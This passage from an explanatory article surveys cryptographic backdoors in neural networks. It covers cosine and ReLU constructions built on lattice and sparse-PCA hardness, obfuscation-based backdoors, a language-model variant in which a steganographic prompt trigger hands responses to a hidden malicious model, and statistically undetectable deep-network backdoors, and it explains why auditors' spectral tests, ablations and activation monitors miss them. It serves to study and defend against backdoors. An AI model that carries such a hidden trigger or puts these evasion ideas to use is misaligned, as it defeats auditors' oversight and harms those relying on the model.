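because $\langle y, u\rangle$ is a whole number. Each dual vector thus provides an equation about $r$, and after the addition of some Gaussian noise these equations are CLWE samples with $r$ as the secret. A CLWE solver can find $r$, and so $u$.

Oded Regev's 2005 proof for LWE includes a quantum procedure that produces shorter dual vectors, given a way to find closest points. Repeating both steps eventually yields vectors short enough to solve the original lattice problem. The procedure loses a factor of about $\sqrt n$ in each round, so the theorem requires a secret of length at least $2\sqrt n$. Snoogle's key has $k$ coordinates and exactly the minimum length, $2\sqrt k$.

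This argument works for every lattice, including the hardest ones. An auditor who could recognise randomly generated backdoors even modestly better than chance could therefore solve the worst cases of a problem that cryptographers have studied for decades. The precise assumption is that at least one of two problems has no efficient quantum algorithm. The first is to decide whether a lattice's shortest vector is shorter than a given length or longer than a certain multiple of it. The second is to find a full set of independent lattice vectors that are all nearly as short as possible.

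*Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE* (2022) later gave a direct reduction from LWE to CLWE. Combined with earlier work on LWE, it shows that CLWE is hard if certain lattice problems are hard for ordinary computers. An auditor who could detect the backdoor with an ordinary computer could therefore also use one to solve those lattice problems, which would be even more surprising than solving them with a quantum computer.

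The strength of the guarantee depends on $k$, the number of coordinates in the key, and much less obviously on the input size $d$. Goldwasser and colleagues sample from a "Gaussian pancakes" distribution in $k$ dimensions and add ordinary Gaussian coordinates to fill the rest, so their proof relies on the hardness of lattice problems in about $k$ dimensions. This works asymptotically because $k$ grows as a power of $d$. But in the example with $d = 10{,}000$ and $k = 10$, the lattices have only about ten dimensions, and such problems are easy to solve at that size.

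Practical lattice-based encryption uses dimensions of 500 or more. With $k = 500$ and the same 10,000 inputs, Snoogle's key would change 500 coordinates and have length 45. Ignoring constants, that is still less than the 100 or so that natural adversarial examples need, but it is much larger than in the first example. Increasing $k$ makes the problem that hides the backdoor harder to solve, but it also makes the change to the input larger.

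### Why spectral tests fail

A spectral test looks for directions in which a set of vectors varies unusually much or little. Such tests are a standard way to find backdoors planted through corrupted training data. One might expect them to detect the stripes along one direction in the weight vectors.

However, the stripes barely affect the variance. Suppose a standard Gaussian is restricted to the half-integers $\pm 0.5, \pm 1.5, \pm 2.5$ and so on, with their original relative probabilities. The result looks nothing like a smooth bell curve, but its variance differs from 1 by only about two parts in ten million. Snoogle's stripes are much finer, with about six per standard deviation for a ten-coordinate key. The variance along that key differs from 1 by less than $10^{-300}$, which is too small to measure with any number of weight vectors an auditor could collect.

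Bruna and colleagues describe a test based on the variances and correlations of the samples. It takes time exponential in the square of the secret's length, so it becomes infeasible once that length reaches $2\sqrt n$. Goldwasser and colleagues cite further evidence that detection is hard. Algorithms that rely only on averages over the samples, including many standard statistical tools, need more than polynomial effort to recognise closely related distributions.

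Without the error $e$, Bruna and colleagues can find the hidden direction efficiently with LLL, a standard lattice algorithm. Snoogle therefore has to leave the products slightly off the half-integers, but it can make the deviations small enough for the cosines to flip reliably.

The backdoor stays hidden because the secret direction $\mathsf{bk}$ is hard to find. An auditor who knew this key could detect the backdoor by computing $\langle g, \mathsf{bk}\rangle$ for a few units and checking whether the fractional parts all lie within 0.02 of one half. An honest network would pass this check with probability 4% for one unit and about one in ten million for five.

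### Hiding a spike in ReLU weights

Goldwasser and colleagues give a second white-box construction, for a network of ReLU units. Each unit outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(\langle g_i, x\rangle)$. The classifier answers $+1$ if the average of these outputs exceeds a threshold $\tau$ learned from the training data.

The honest trainer draws each $g_i$ from $N(0, I)$, the standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions. Snoogle draws it from

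$$N(0,\; I + \theta vv^{\mathsf T}),$$

where $v$ is a secret vector of length 1 with only $k$ non-zero coordinates. The weights then have variance $1 + \theta$ along $v$ and variance 1 in every direction at right angles to it. Principal component analysis (PCA) is the usual method for finding directions of high variance, and finding one that involves only a few coordinates is called sparse PCA.

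Adding $\lambda v$ to an input activates the backdoor. For inputs of length 1, the average ReLU output is normally about $1/\sqrt{2\pi} = 0.40$. Let $\theta = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 3$, and suppose the input is nearly at right angles to $v$, as most inputs are. For the triggered input $x'$, the standard deviation of $\langle g_i, x'\rangle$ is $\sqrt{1 + 9 \times 1.5} = 3.8$, and the average output rises to 1.52, which exceeds any threshold near the values ordinary inputs produce. The construction works only in this direction, so it can turn a "deny" into an "approve" but not the reverse.

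Most of this increase comes from making the input longer, not from the hidden direction. The same change would raise the average to 1.26 in an honest network, because ReLU units respond more strongly to longer inputs. The backdoor is undetectable, but at these values it gives its owner little advantage, since someone without the key could match Snoogle's 1.52 by adding almost any vector of length 3.7 instead of 3.

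Goldwasser and colleagues say they made no effort to optimise it. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, also criticise the network itself, because tuning only a single threshold severely limits what it can learn. For inputs of length 1, the average is close to 0.40 almost regardless of the input. The construction is more interesting for how it hides the direction $v$.

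#### What an auditor could see with unlimited time

Whether an auditor can find $v$ depends on $\theta$, on $k$, and on the number of weight vectors she can examine, which equals the number of units $m$. She could start by checking the variance of each coordinate separately. The extra variance $\theta$ is shared among $k$ coordinates, so each has an excess of only about $\theta/k$. Chance alone produces excesses of order $\sqrt{\log d / m}$ somewhere among the $d$ coordinates. The check therefore works only if

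$$\theta \gtrsim k\sqrt{\frac{\log d}{m}}.$$

With unlimited time she could examine every possible set of $k$ coordinates. When she reached the right set, she would see the whole excess $\theta$ at once. She would also have many more sets in which chance could mislead her, but that costs her less than she gains, and the search succeeds once

$$\theta \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{k\log d}{m}}.$$

With $d = m = 10{,}000$ and $k = 20$, and ignoring constants, the exhaustive search works from about $\theta = 0.14$, while the coordinate check needs about 0.61. Between these thresholds, the weights contain enough information to reveal the backdoor, but no known efficient method can extract it. The exhaustive search would have to check roughly $4 \times 10^{61}$ sets of coordinates.

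An ordinary spectral test does no better. When there are as many weight vectors as coordinates, chance alone produces directions with observed variance as high as 4. A planted direction stands out from these only if $\theta$ exceeds 1.

These thresholds also constrain Snoogle. If $m$ grows in proportion to $d$ but $k$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt d$, the coordinate check becomes more sensitive as the network gets larger. Snoogle then has to lower $\theta$ and compensate with a larger change $\lambda$ to the input.

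#### The planted clique assumption

No known method works between the two thresholds, but this doesn't prove that none exists. The evidence that none does comes from another problem, called planted clique. In one example, a party has a million guests, and a coin toss decides whether each pair know each other. The largest group in which everybody knows everybody will have at most about 40 members. Someone then secretly picks 200 guests and introduces them all to each other. A group that large would almost never arise by chance, and an exhaustive search would find it, but nobody knows an efficient way to detect it. Known efficient methods need a group of around 1,000, the square root of the number of guests.

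Matthew Brennan and Guy Bresler showed that an efficient test for sparse PCA in the hard range would give an efficient test for planted cliques. An auditor who could efficiently detect the ReLU backdoor would therefore refute the widely held conjecture that no such test exists. This assumption differs from the hardness of CLWE because deployed encryption does not depend on planted clique.

The guarantee is also weaker. Eggen and colleagues note that the auditor's advantage against the ReLU backdoor tends to zero as the network grows but is not negligible in the cryptographic sense, so an auditor might accumulate evidence across many models from the same supplier.

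### The cosine backdoor in ordinary code

Collins and colleagues' September 2026 implementation of the cosine version has 64 input coordinates, 1,200 units and a key that changes 10 coordinates. They trained it on 6,000 examples. The backdoored model was 68.8% accurate, compared with 68.4% for a clean model trained on the same data.

Adding the true key flipped 86.9% of the predictions, and adding a random false key flipped 48.9%. (A later table in the paper gives 82.8% for the true key with the same settings.) Under the theorem, the true key should flip essentially all predictions.

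The researchers traced the shortfall to their choice of tolerance. Their program picked the loosest tolerance that met a certain condition, which let the products stray up to 0.1 from a half-integer. One unit with such an error still flips fairly well, but the errors of 1,200 units can add up to more than the classifier's margin. When they tightened the tolerance to 0.001, the true key flipped 99.8% of the predictions with one sampling method and 99.9% with another. The false key still flipped 48.8% and 50.0%.

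A simple sampler, which draws honest vectors and discards those that miss the half-integers, is slow at the tighter tolerance. It keeps about one in five vectors at a tolerance of 0.1, but for keys with 32 or more coordinates and the stricter setting, Collins and colleagues would have had to draw between ten million and a hundred million vectors to fill 1,200 units. They instead derived a formula for picking a stripe first and then placing the vector within it, so that every draw is usable.

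The false key flips the decision on nearly half of inputs, which means that the classifier treats the shifted input as unrelated to the original. The cosines change so quickly that a random shift of length 6.3 scrambles all of them. An outsider who tried five such shifts on an application would have about a 97% chance of flipping the decision at least once, if the attempts are independent. The true key's advantage is that it works on the first try for nearly every input. The outsider's success fits the finding of Bogdanov and colleagues that an outsider can outperform the key holder in this construction.

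Six tests compared the backdoored model with a clean one. Three examined the weights. Two of these checked whether the weights follow a bell curve, and the third counted directions with more variance than chance would produce. The other three tests compared the distribution of raw scores, the share of each answer, and the spread of confidence in the models' outputs on held-out inputs. None of the six found a difference at the usual 5% significance level. The researchers repeated the weight and score comparisons at ten settings, with up to 128 inputs and 40 key coordinates, and again found no significant difference.

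Collins and colleagues also ran the six tests on pairs of clean models, again found no difference, and took this as a check that the tests had enough power. But this comparison shows only that the tests don't raise false alarms. Measuring their power would require running them on a model with a backdoor they ought to catch. The weight tests are also limited because they look at individual weights and at variances, which Gaussian pancakes reproduce almost perfectly whether or not CLWE is hard. A backdoored model would therefore pass them even at sizes where a determined cryptanalyst could find the key.

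The researchers did not check their dimensions against any known hardness threshold, and they warn that their results do not show that these sizes are cryptographically meaningful. They compare the situation to factoring, which is hard in general but easy for small numbers.

### No separate trigger detector

The cosine network has nothing like the signature verifier, which an auditor might find by tracing pathways. Collins and colleagues stress that their code contains no branch and no check for the key. A triggered application passes through the same cosines and output weights as any other. Every unit helps both to classify ordinary applications and to flip the decision on triggered ones.

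Auditors often switch off parts of a network to find out which ones produce a behaviour. That doesn't isolate this backdoor, because the key flips the sign of every unit's cosine. If the auditor removes half of the units, the key still flips the remaining cosines and therefore their sum. The bank could even discard Snoogle's output weights and train its own on the same cosines, and the key would still flip most decisions, because it reverses the cosines before the output weights are applied.

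The auditor would also learn little from the activations. On a triggered input, each unit's output has nearly the same size as on the original input, but the opposite sign. Each value is normal on its own, so a monitor for unusually strong activations would not flag it. The auditor would see something strange only if she had both inputs. The layer's outputs for the two would be almost exact negatives of each other, whereas those for two unrelated inputs have almost no correlation.

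If she searches for a change to the input that reverses the whole layer, her guess has to be almost exactly right before it has any visible effect. If it misses the key by a distance of 0.3, out of a total length of 6.3, only about a sixth of the reversal remains. Further away, the effect disappears into random fluctuations, so she can't tell which guesses are closer to the key and improve them step by step. The CLWE assumption also rules out any other efficient way to find the key.

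The ReLU version has no specialised units either. Its hidden direction slightly enlarges the weights on $k$ coordinates throughout the layer. But a triggered input would be easier to notice, since it nearly quadruples the average activation in the example above.

### Where the construction stops

Activate adds the same key to every input, so anyone who has an original application and its triggered version can subtract the first from the second to obtain the key. Every customer of Snoogle's profile-cleaning service has such a pair, so even the first customer could use the key to offer a competing service. With the signature backdoor, customers learn nothing that helps them make new triggers.

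A leaked key would also expose the backdoor, because the bank could multiply the key with the weight vectors, see that all the products lie near half-integers, and prove to anyone that Snoogle had rigged them. Even without a matching pair, repeated use may be detectable. Collins and colleagues point out that a fixed offset recurring in stored inputs could form a pattern, although they did not study how easily an auditor would find it. The theorem does not rule out this kind of detection because it covers only the model.

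Collins and colleagues note that the construction also assumes inputs made of continuous numbers that remain meaningful after the key is added. This might hold for an image, but it might not hold for a loan application, where adding the key could shift the applicant's age or produce a fractional number of dependants.

The larger restriction is that both constructions have a single hidden layer, and the proofs rely on that layer remaining random. Modern networks also start from random weights, but training adjusts every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor planted in the starting weights could survive training. Choudhary and colleagues, and Eggen and colleagues, have since tried to apply the sparse PCA idea to pretrained image classifiers, where it is much less clear what weights without a backdoor should look like.

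## Backdoors in obfuscated networks

The cosine and ReLU backdoors stay hidden from an auditor who reads the weights, but they only fit networks with a single random layer. The signature backdoor fits any classifier, but an auditor can find its circuit. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Learning and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) shows how to plant a backdoor that is both non-replicable and white-box undetectable in essentially any trained network, by passing the finished network through a cryptographic obfuscator. The backdoor is undetectable only if honest suppliers obfuscate their networks too.

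### What an obfuscator promises

An obfuscator is a compiler that makes a program very hard to understand without changing what it does. Ideally, someone who has the obfuscated program could learn nothing from it that she couldn't learn by running it. In 2001, Boaz Barak and colleagues called this ideal a "virtual black box" and proved that no obfuscator can achieve it for every program. They also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation, or iO.

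An indistinguishability obfuscator $iO$ is an efficient randomised algorithm that rewrites Boolean circuits, which are programs made of AND, OR and NOT gates. It must meet two conditions. First, $iO(C)$ must give the same output as $C$ on every input. Second, if two circuits $C_0$ and $C_1$ have the same size and agree on every input, no efficient algorithm can distinguish $iO(C_0)$ from $iO(C_1)$ with more than a negligible advantage.

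A compiler can hide the structure of a tiny circuit by replacing it with a lookup table. For a circuit with ten input bits, the table lists all 1,024 outputs. Any two circuits that compute the same function produce the same table, so the table doesn't reveal which circuit it came from. With 64 input bits, the table would need $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ rows. Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) is meant to give nearly the same protection with a program of manageable size.

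iO promises nothing else. If every circuit that computes some function gives away a secret, the obfuscated circuit gives it away too. And if two circuits disagree on even one input, the definition allows their obfuscated versions to look completely different.

A backdoored classifier disagrees with the clean one on every triggered input, so obfuscating both doesn't automatically make them look alike. Obfuscation can also produce a model that looks nothing like the output of natural training, as Goldwasser and colleagues point out about earlier work by Ankur Moitra, Elchanan Mossel and Colin Sandon. Those three had used obfuscation to build a model that fits its training data perfectly and gets everything else wrong, yet is indistinguishable from one that generalises well.

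Kalavasis and colleagues use a pseudorandom generator to get around the disagreement on triggered inputs. They also obfuscate the clean models, so that a network's odd appearance does not reveal a backdoor.

### From network to circuit and back

Snoogle starts with a trained network $f$ that takes $n$ numbers between 0 and 1 and outputs another number in that range. Snoogle doesn't need to interfere with the training or even know how it was done.

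It first converts the network into a Boolean circuit $C$ by keeping $k$ bits of each input number and compiling the network's arithmetic into gates. Suppose $f$ is $L$-Lipschitz, meaning its output never changes by more than $L$ times the largest change in any input number. The circuit's output is then within $L/2^k$ of the network's. For $L = 100$ and $k = 32$, the error is about 0.00000002.

Snoogle then inserts the backdoor. It splits the bits of each input number into $k'$ leading bits, which carry the content, and trailing bits, which hardly matter. Let $x_C$ be all the leading bits together, and divide the trailing bits into a part $x_{\text{seed}}$ and a part $x_{\text{sig}}$. The backdoored circuit is

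$$\tilde C(x) = \begin{cases} c & \text{if } \mathrm{PRG}(x_{\text{seed}}) = r \text{ and } \mathrm{Verify}(\mathsf{vk}, x_C, x_{\text{sig}}) \text{ accepts,} \\ C(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $c$ is the output Snoogle wants, such as "approve", and PRG is the pseudorandom generator, a public function that stretches a short string into a longer one. Snoogle picks a random seed $s^*$ and stores $r = \mathrm{PRG}(s^*)$ in the circuit, but not $s^*$. The backdoor key consists of $s^*$ and the signing key.

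To make a trigger, Snoogle signs the leading bits of an input and writes the seed and the signature into the trailing bits. With $k' = 16$ and $k = 24$, this changes each input number by at most 1/65,536 of its range. Eighty such numbers have 640 trailing bits, enough for a 128-bit seed and a 512-bit signature.

Next, Snoogle obfuscates $\tilde C$ and turns the result back into a neural network. ReLU neurons can imitate gates easily, but reading the bits of a real number is harder. A bit jumps from 0 to 1 at a boundary, but a ReLU network's output can't, so the network misreads inputs very close to a boundary. Kalavasis and colleagues therefore run the circuit on $2n+1$ slightly shifted copies of the input and take the median of the results. Most copies avoid every boundary, so the misread ones can't push the median outside the range of the correct results.

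(Their theorem about this step assumes that neighbouring inputs always get nearly equal outputs, which is false next to a trigger. The backdoor should work anyway, because the shifted copies of a triggered input all share its first $k$ bits.)

An honest supplier follows the same procedure but leaves out the insertion.

### Why the generator hides the backdoor

A pseudorandom generator is secure if no efficient algorithm can tell its outputs, for random seeds, from truly random strings. Such generators exist if one-way functions exist. The generator used here doubles the length of its seed. With 128-bit seeds, there are at most $2^{128}$ possible outputs among $2^{256}$ strings, so a truly random string has at most a $2^{-128}$ chance of being an output.

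The proof introduces a decoy, which is the backdoored circuit with a truly random $r$ in place of $\mathrm{PRG}(s^*)$. If Alice, the auditor, could tell the two circuits apart after obfuscation, anyone could use her to test whether a string came from the generator, by putting the string into the circuit as $r$. That would contradict the generator's security.

Almost certainly, no seed produces the decoy's $r$. The decoy's check then never passes, so it has no triggers and computes the same function as the clean circuit. If the two circuits have the same size, iO guarantees that Alice can't tell them apart. Her advantage in telling backdoored models from clean ones is at most the sum of her advantages in these two comparisons, both of which are negligible. Converting the circuits back into networks doesn't help her, since she could have done that herself.

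The signature check alone could not have served this purpose. Valid signatures exist for every verification key, so a circuit with only that check differs from the clean one on some inputs, and iO's guarantee would not apply to the pair.

Kalavasis and colleagues also explain why a hard logic puzzle wouldn't work in place of the generator. Snoogle might store a formula that some assignment of true and false satisfies, while an honest supplier stores one that nothing satisfies. Telling the two apart is believed to be hard, but only in the sense that no efficient algorithm handles every formula. For any particular satisfiable formula, some auditor's program already contains the answer. Undetectability requires a problem that is hard for randomly drawn instances, which the generator provides.

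The signature makes the backdoor non-replicable. Every trigger contains the same seed, so without a signature the first customer could copy the seed into a friend's application. The circuit contains only the verification key, so reading it would not reveal the secret signing key, although Kalavasis and colleagues write that obfuscation is essential here to hide that key. The signature backdoor of 2022 was also non-replicable, even though its circuit was visible.

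Obfuscation prevents the auditor from forcing the signature check to "accept". The theorem rules out any efficient method of exposing the hidden behaviour this way, unless the same method also finds something comparable in clean models.

### Hiding a trigger in a prompt

Language models take text as input, and words have no trailing bits to overwrite. Kalavasis and colleagues instead assume that Snoogle has a steganographic function, which hides one message inside another. Given a prompt $t$ and a string of bits $m$, the function returns an altered prompt $\sigma(t, m)$, and an inverse function recovers $m$ from the altered prompt.

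The model Snoogle delivers contains two language models, one honest and one malicious. The circuit extracts the hidden bits from each prompt, applies the generator and compares the result with $r$. If they match, the malicious model writes the response, and otherwise the honest one does. The proof of undetectability is the same as before.

Kalavasis and colleagues sketch, but do not build, a steganographic function in which a word's normal spelling stands for 0 and a common typo for 1. At one bit per word, a 128-bit seed would take 128 words, about 64 of them misspelled, which a reader would surely notice. The theorem is still correct because it concerns what an auditor can learn from the model, and their definition requires only that the hidden bits can be recovered, not that the altered prompt looks normal.

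The language-model version also leaves out the signature. It isn't clear which part of a prompt Snoogle should sign, since text has no equivalent of leading bits. Without a signature, anyone who extracts the seed from one triggered prompt can hide it in others. Kalavasis and colleagues leave non-replicability, which would prevent this, for future work.

iO protects only circuits of equal size, so an honest supplier has to pad its circuit with idle gates until it is as large as a backdoored one. If the malicious language model is as large as the honest one and shares no gates with it, this padding roughly doubles the size of every clean model.

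### Two populations of unreadable models

The theorem shows that an auditor can't tell an obfuscated backdoored network from an obfuscated clean one. All the clean networks in this comparison are therefore ones that nobody can read. The theorem doesn't cover telling an obfuscated network from an ordinary one, which she can almost certainly do, because the obfuscated network's weights simulate an enormous scrambled circuit, while the ordinary network's weights came out of training.

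Kalavasis and colleagues published a version of their paper at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, under the title *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*. It explicitly assumes that honest suppliers obfuscate their networks. They think white-box undetectable backdoors are unlikely to exist for arbitrary training procedures, so they needed some restriction. Bogdanov and colleagues object that this restriction makes the honest models contrived.

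So the bank could require Snoogle to deliver the network as training left it, and reject anything that contains an obfuscated circuit. This would defeat the construction, and the bank wouldn't need any skill at finding backdoors. Kalavasis and colleagues don't discuss this option. They suggest adding noise to the input, which would scramble the trailing bits, or having another language model correct the typos in a prompt. They accept that such measures could stop their particular backdoors, but expect that modified attacks could get past them.

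Kalavasis and colleagues give reasons why an honest supplier might want to obfuscate a model. Companies often keep the weights of their best models secret so that competitors can't copy them, and they pay to answer every user's queries on their own computers. If they could obfuscate a model well enough, they could let customers run it themselves. The researchers compare this with Microsoft Office, which Microsoft distributes as machine code without the source. Obfuscation might also protect people whose personal details were in the training data, because some attacks that recover such data work much better with access to the weights. The researchers acknowledge that it doesn't stop privacy attacks that only need the model's answers.

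Protecting trade secrets is a reasonable motive for wanting a virtual black box, but the theorem uses indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), which gives a weaker guarantee. The claim that customers would learn nothing beyond the model's answers describes the virtual black box, the 2001 ideal. iO ensures only that the obfuscated network reveals no more than any other circuit of the same size that computes the same function. This may protect the supplier's trade secrets quite well, but the definition doesn't guarantee it.

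Refusing an obfuscated network also helps the bank only if it can get readable weights instead. A supplier worried about copying could keep the model on its own servers and let the bank query it. The bank would then be exposed to the original signature backdoor, which is black-box undetectable and needs no obfuscation. As a compromise, an independent inspector could examine the readable network under a confidentiality agreement and then obfuscate it herself. Snoogle could not insert anything after the inspection, but it could already have planted one of the backdoors that hide in random weights.

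### The assumptions and the cost

For years, every proposed iO scheme relied on assumptions that few cryptographers trusted. In 2021, Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai published a construction based on well-studied problems. One of those problems involves pairing groups, which are built from elliptic curves, and a large quantum computer could solve it.

Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) describe the existence of iO that withstands quantum computers as the field's most pressing question. The current lattice-based candidates all use new, non-standard assumptions, and cryptographers have broken many of them. Branco and colleagues asked whether, assuming only LWE, the problem could be reduced to obfuscating pseudorandom functions, a narrower class of programs.

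The security of the obfuscated backdoor is therefore less certain than that of the cosine backdoor, which relies on lattice problems that are supposed to resist quantum computers. If somebody broke the obfuscator later, a bank that had kept its copy of the model might be able to find a backdoor planted years earlier.

Efficiency is a bigger obstacle. In their slides on *Quasilinear Indistinguishability Obfuscation via Propositional Proofs of Equivalence*, Shi, Ma and Dai list two problems with provably secure iO. The obfuscated program is polynomially larger than the original, and there is an "input-length barrier", which arises because the security proofs of known constructions lose a factor that grows exponentially with the number of input bits. A small CIFAR-10 image has 24,576 bits, so the underlying problem would have to be hard enough to absorb a factor of around $2^{24{,}576}$, which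 requires enormous keys.

Dujmovic, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *How to use Polynomially-Hard iO*, use an obfuscator for circuits to obfuscate programs that accept inputs of any length, with a weaker hardness assumption than earlier work needed. But their guarantee covers only pairs of programs whose equivalence can be proved in a formal system called Cook's theory PV. It isn't obvious that the backdoor proof meets this condition. The decoy and the clean circuit are equivalent only because no seed produces $r$, and nobody knows a short proof of that for a typical generator.

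Programmers have begun to implement iO. Machina iO, a research team in the Ethereum Foundation's PSE programme, set a target of obfuscating and running programs with at least 64 input bits in the third quarter of 2026. Its roadmap calls this the first practical iO "beyond lookup-table scale". Zero Knowledge, a podcast that interviewed two of the team's members, said that their approach depends on new assumptions, including two variants of LWE called all-product and evasive LWE, and described iO as still far from truly practical. In 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues also judged the obfuscated backdoors themselves to be far from practical. Even if Machina iO meets its target, obfuscating a network that classifies CIFAR-10 images would involve 384 times as many input bits and a circuit containing the entire network.

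## Statistically undetectable backdoors in deep networks

The white-box backdoors described so far either need a network with a single random layer or stay hidden only among obfuscated networks. Bogdanov and colleagues (ICML 2026) plant one in networks with many layers and ordinary-looking weights. Even an auditor with unlimited computing power gains only a small advantage in detecting it. Unlike the earlier keys, this one produces pairs of different inputs that receive almost the same output.

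### A first layer that compresses

The network takes $n$ whole numbers, such as the brightness values of an image's pixels. Its first layer multiplies them by a matrix $A$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, where $m$ is much smaller than $n$. The trainer fills $A$ with independent standard Gaussian numbers and never changes them. Training sets the later layers, which together form a function $g$, so the whole network computes

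$$M(x) = g(Ax).$$

Engineers often compress data this way because of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma (1984). A random matrix will almost certainly preserve all the distances between points in a reasonably small set, up to a common scale and a small error, if the points are fixed before the matrix is drawn.

The later layers must neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. Formally, there must be positive constants $a \le b$ such that

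$$a\,\|u - v\| \;\le\; \|g(u) - g(v)\| \;\le\; b\,\|u - v\|$$

for all $u$ and $v$. The ratio $\beta = b/a$ is the distortion. This condition rules out ordinary ReLU units, which turn every negative number into zero. Bogdanov and colleagues use "leaky" ones, which multiply negative numbers by a small constant such as 0.01. It also rules out a second compressing layer. They need the condition so that any two inputs with nearly equal outputs must already be nearly equal after the first layer, where the cryptography applies.

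The inputs must be whole numbers because otherwise anyone could find such pairs. A matrix with more columns than rows maps some nonzero vectors to zero, and anyone can find them by solving linear equations. An outsider could round one of these solutions to whole numbers, but with $n = 784$ the rounding errors add up to about 8 in each of the layer's outputs. With the backdoor described next, the corresponding figure is about 0.001 when $m = 49$.

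### Planting the vector

Snoogle picks a vector $z$ whose $n$ entries are each $+1$ or $-1$ at random. It then draws each row $r$ of the matrix honestly and corrects it. The inner product $\langle r, z\rangle$ is typically around $\sqrt n$, or 28 for $n = 784$. Snoogle draws a tiny random number $t$ to replace it, and uses the row

$$r' = r - \frac{\langle r, z\rangle - t}{n}\, z,$$

whose inner product with $z$ is exactly $t$. This moves every weight in the row by the same amount, up or down depending on the sign in $z$. The amount is typically $1/\sqrt n$, or 0.036, while the weights themselves are typically around 1.

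Snoogle trains the later layers as an honest supplier would, and activates the backdoor by adding the backdoor key, the vector $z$, to an input. Since $A(x + z) = Ax + Az$ and $Az$ is almost zero, the later layers receive nearly the same numbers for $x + z$ as for $x$, for every input $x$.

### Distance and strength

The first half of the main theorem gives an upper bound of about $\sqrt{m/n}$ on the total variation distance between the full weights of honest and backdoored networks. This distance is the largest advantage any auditor could have in telling them apart, however long she computes.

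The second half concerns the backdoor's strength, which Bogdanov and colleagues define as

$$\frac{\text{smallest } \|M(x') - M(x)\| \text{ that an efficient outsider can achieve}}{\text{largest } \|M(x + z) - M(x)\| \text{ over all inputs } x}.$$

The outsider sees the whole network and may choose any two different whole-number inputs within a fixed range. The key holder has to cope with every $x$. A strength of 1,000 means that the key holder's worst pair is still a thousand times closer together than the outsider's best. The theorem guarantees a strength of at least about

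$$\frac{2^{n/m}}{\sqrt{nm}\cdot\beta}.$$

After the first layer, the key holder's two inputs are at most about $\sqrt{nm}/2^{n/m}$ apart. Under the hardness assumption, an outsider can't find two inputs that are much less than 1 apart after that layer. Dividing the outsider's bound by the key holder's gives the formula without $\beta$, and $\beta$ accounts for the later layers, which can stretch the key holder's distance and shrink the outsider's.

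Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a layer with $n = 784$ and $m = 49$ gives a distance of 0.25 and a strength of $2^{16}/(196\beta)$, or about $334/\beta$. More compression helps Snoogle on both measures. With $n = 10{,}000$ and $m = 100$, the distance falls to 0.1 and the strength rises to about $10^{27}/\beta$.

The distortion can greatly reduce the guaranteed strength. Each layer of leaky ReLU units with the common setting of 0.01 can multiply $\beta$ by 100. In the smaller network, one such layer would leave a guaranteed strength of about 3, and two would leave no guarantee. The larger network could have 13 such layers and still keep a guarantee.

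An auditor may still be able to detect a "statistically undetectable" backdoor more often than chance. At a distance of 0.25, an auditor with enough computing power could be right 62.5% of the time if a coin toss decided whether she received a backdoored or a clean network. Including the logarithmic factor that the example ignores would raise the bounds to about 0.42 and 0.21. Unlike Goldwasser and colleagues' guarantee, the new one covers auditors with unlimited computation, but the advantage it allows them shrinks too slowly to count as negligible.

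The auditor can get part of that advantage by squaring all the weights in the first layer and adding them up. For an honest layer with $n = 784$ and $m = 49$, the sum averages 38,416, with a standard deviation of 277. Snoogle's correction removes nearly all of each row's component along $z$, which lowers the average by about 49. A test with its threshold halfway between the two averages has an advantage of about 0.07, or about 0.03 for the larger layer. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that, as the layer grows, no test can beat this one by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

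### An outsider who beats the key holder

The earlier cosine backdoor, whose secrecy rests on CLWE, has a strength below 1 by this measure because an efficient attacker without the key can outdo the key holder. Bogdanov and colleagues credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with pointing this out.

They don't describe the attack, but random shifts as long as the key (6.3 in the earlier example) flip nearly half of the decisions. Much shorter shifts should work about as well, because a shift of only 0.5 reduces the correlation between the layer's old and new outputs to $e^{-2\pi^2 \times 0.25}$, or about 0.7%. An outsider who tried a few shifts of that length could probably flip the decision with a change about a twelfth as long as Snoogle's.

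### Why planting barely changes the matrix

It is tempting to think that Snoogle's matrix has exactly the honest distribution, since $z$ is random and each row is Gaussian apart from one condition. This is slightly wrong. Call a vector of $+1$s and $-1$s a colliding vector for $A$ if every entry of $Az$ is at most $\kappa\sqrt n$ in size, for a small fixed $\kappa$, and let $N(A)$ be the number of such vectors. Snoogle chooses $z$ first and then a matrix for which $z$ is a colliding vector. A matrix with twice as many colliding vectors as another can arise from twice as many choices of $z$, so Snoogle's procedure favours it by a factor of two. In general,

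$$\rho_{\text{backdoored}}(A) = \rho_{\text{honest}}(A)\cdot\frac{N(A)}{\mathbb{E}[N]},$$

where the two $\rho$'s are probability densities and $\mathbb{E}[N]$ is the average number of colliding vectors in an honest matrix.

If all matrices had the same number of colliding vectors, the two distributions would be identical. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore show that this number, $N$, is usually close to its average by bounding $\mathbb{E}[N^2]/\mathbb{E}[N]^2$, which would be 1 if $N$ never varied. With strong compression and a suitable $\kappa$, the ratio exceeds 1 by only about $m/n$, apart from a logarithmic factor and a term that vanishes as $m$ grows. A standard inequality then bounds the total variation distance by about $\sqrt{m/n}$.

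The proof is harder than its counterparts in cryptography, where constructions usually rely on modular arithmetic, whose symmetries keep the number of solutions almost constant. In a neural network, similar inputs produce similar results, so whether one vector collides affects the chance that others do. Most of the variation in the number of solutions comes from pairs of vectors that are almost at right angles. The vectors in each such pair affect each other's chances only weakly, but these pairs vastly outnumber close ones.

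This argument uses no hardness assumption, so a fast algorithm for lattice problems would not change how close the two populations of networks are.

### What the trainer knows

The same calculation shows that honest networks have colliding vectors too. There are $2^n$ candidates, and each row nearly cancels a given one with probability $q \approx 0.8\kappa$, so an honest matrix has on average

$$\mathbb{E}[N] = 2^n q^m$$

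of them. If $\kappa$ is $2.5 \times 2^{-n/m}$, for instance, this comes to about $2^m$. For the layer with 49 rows, that is around 560 trillion.

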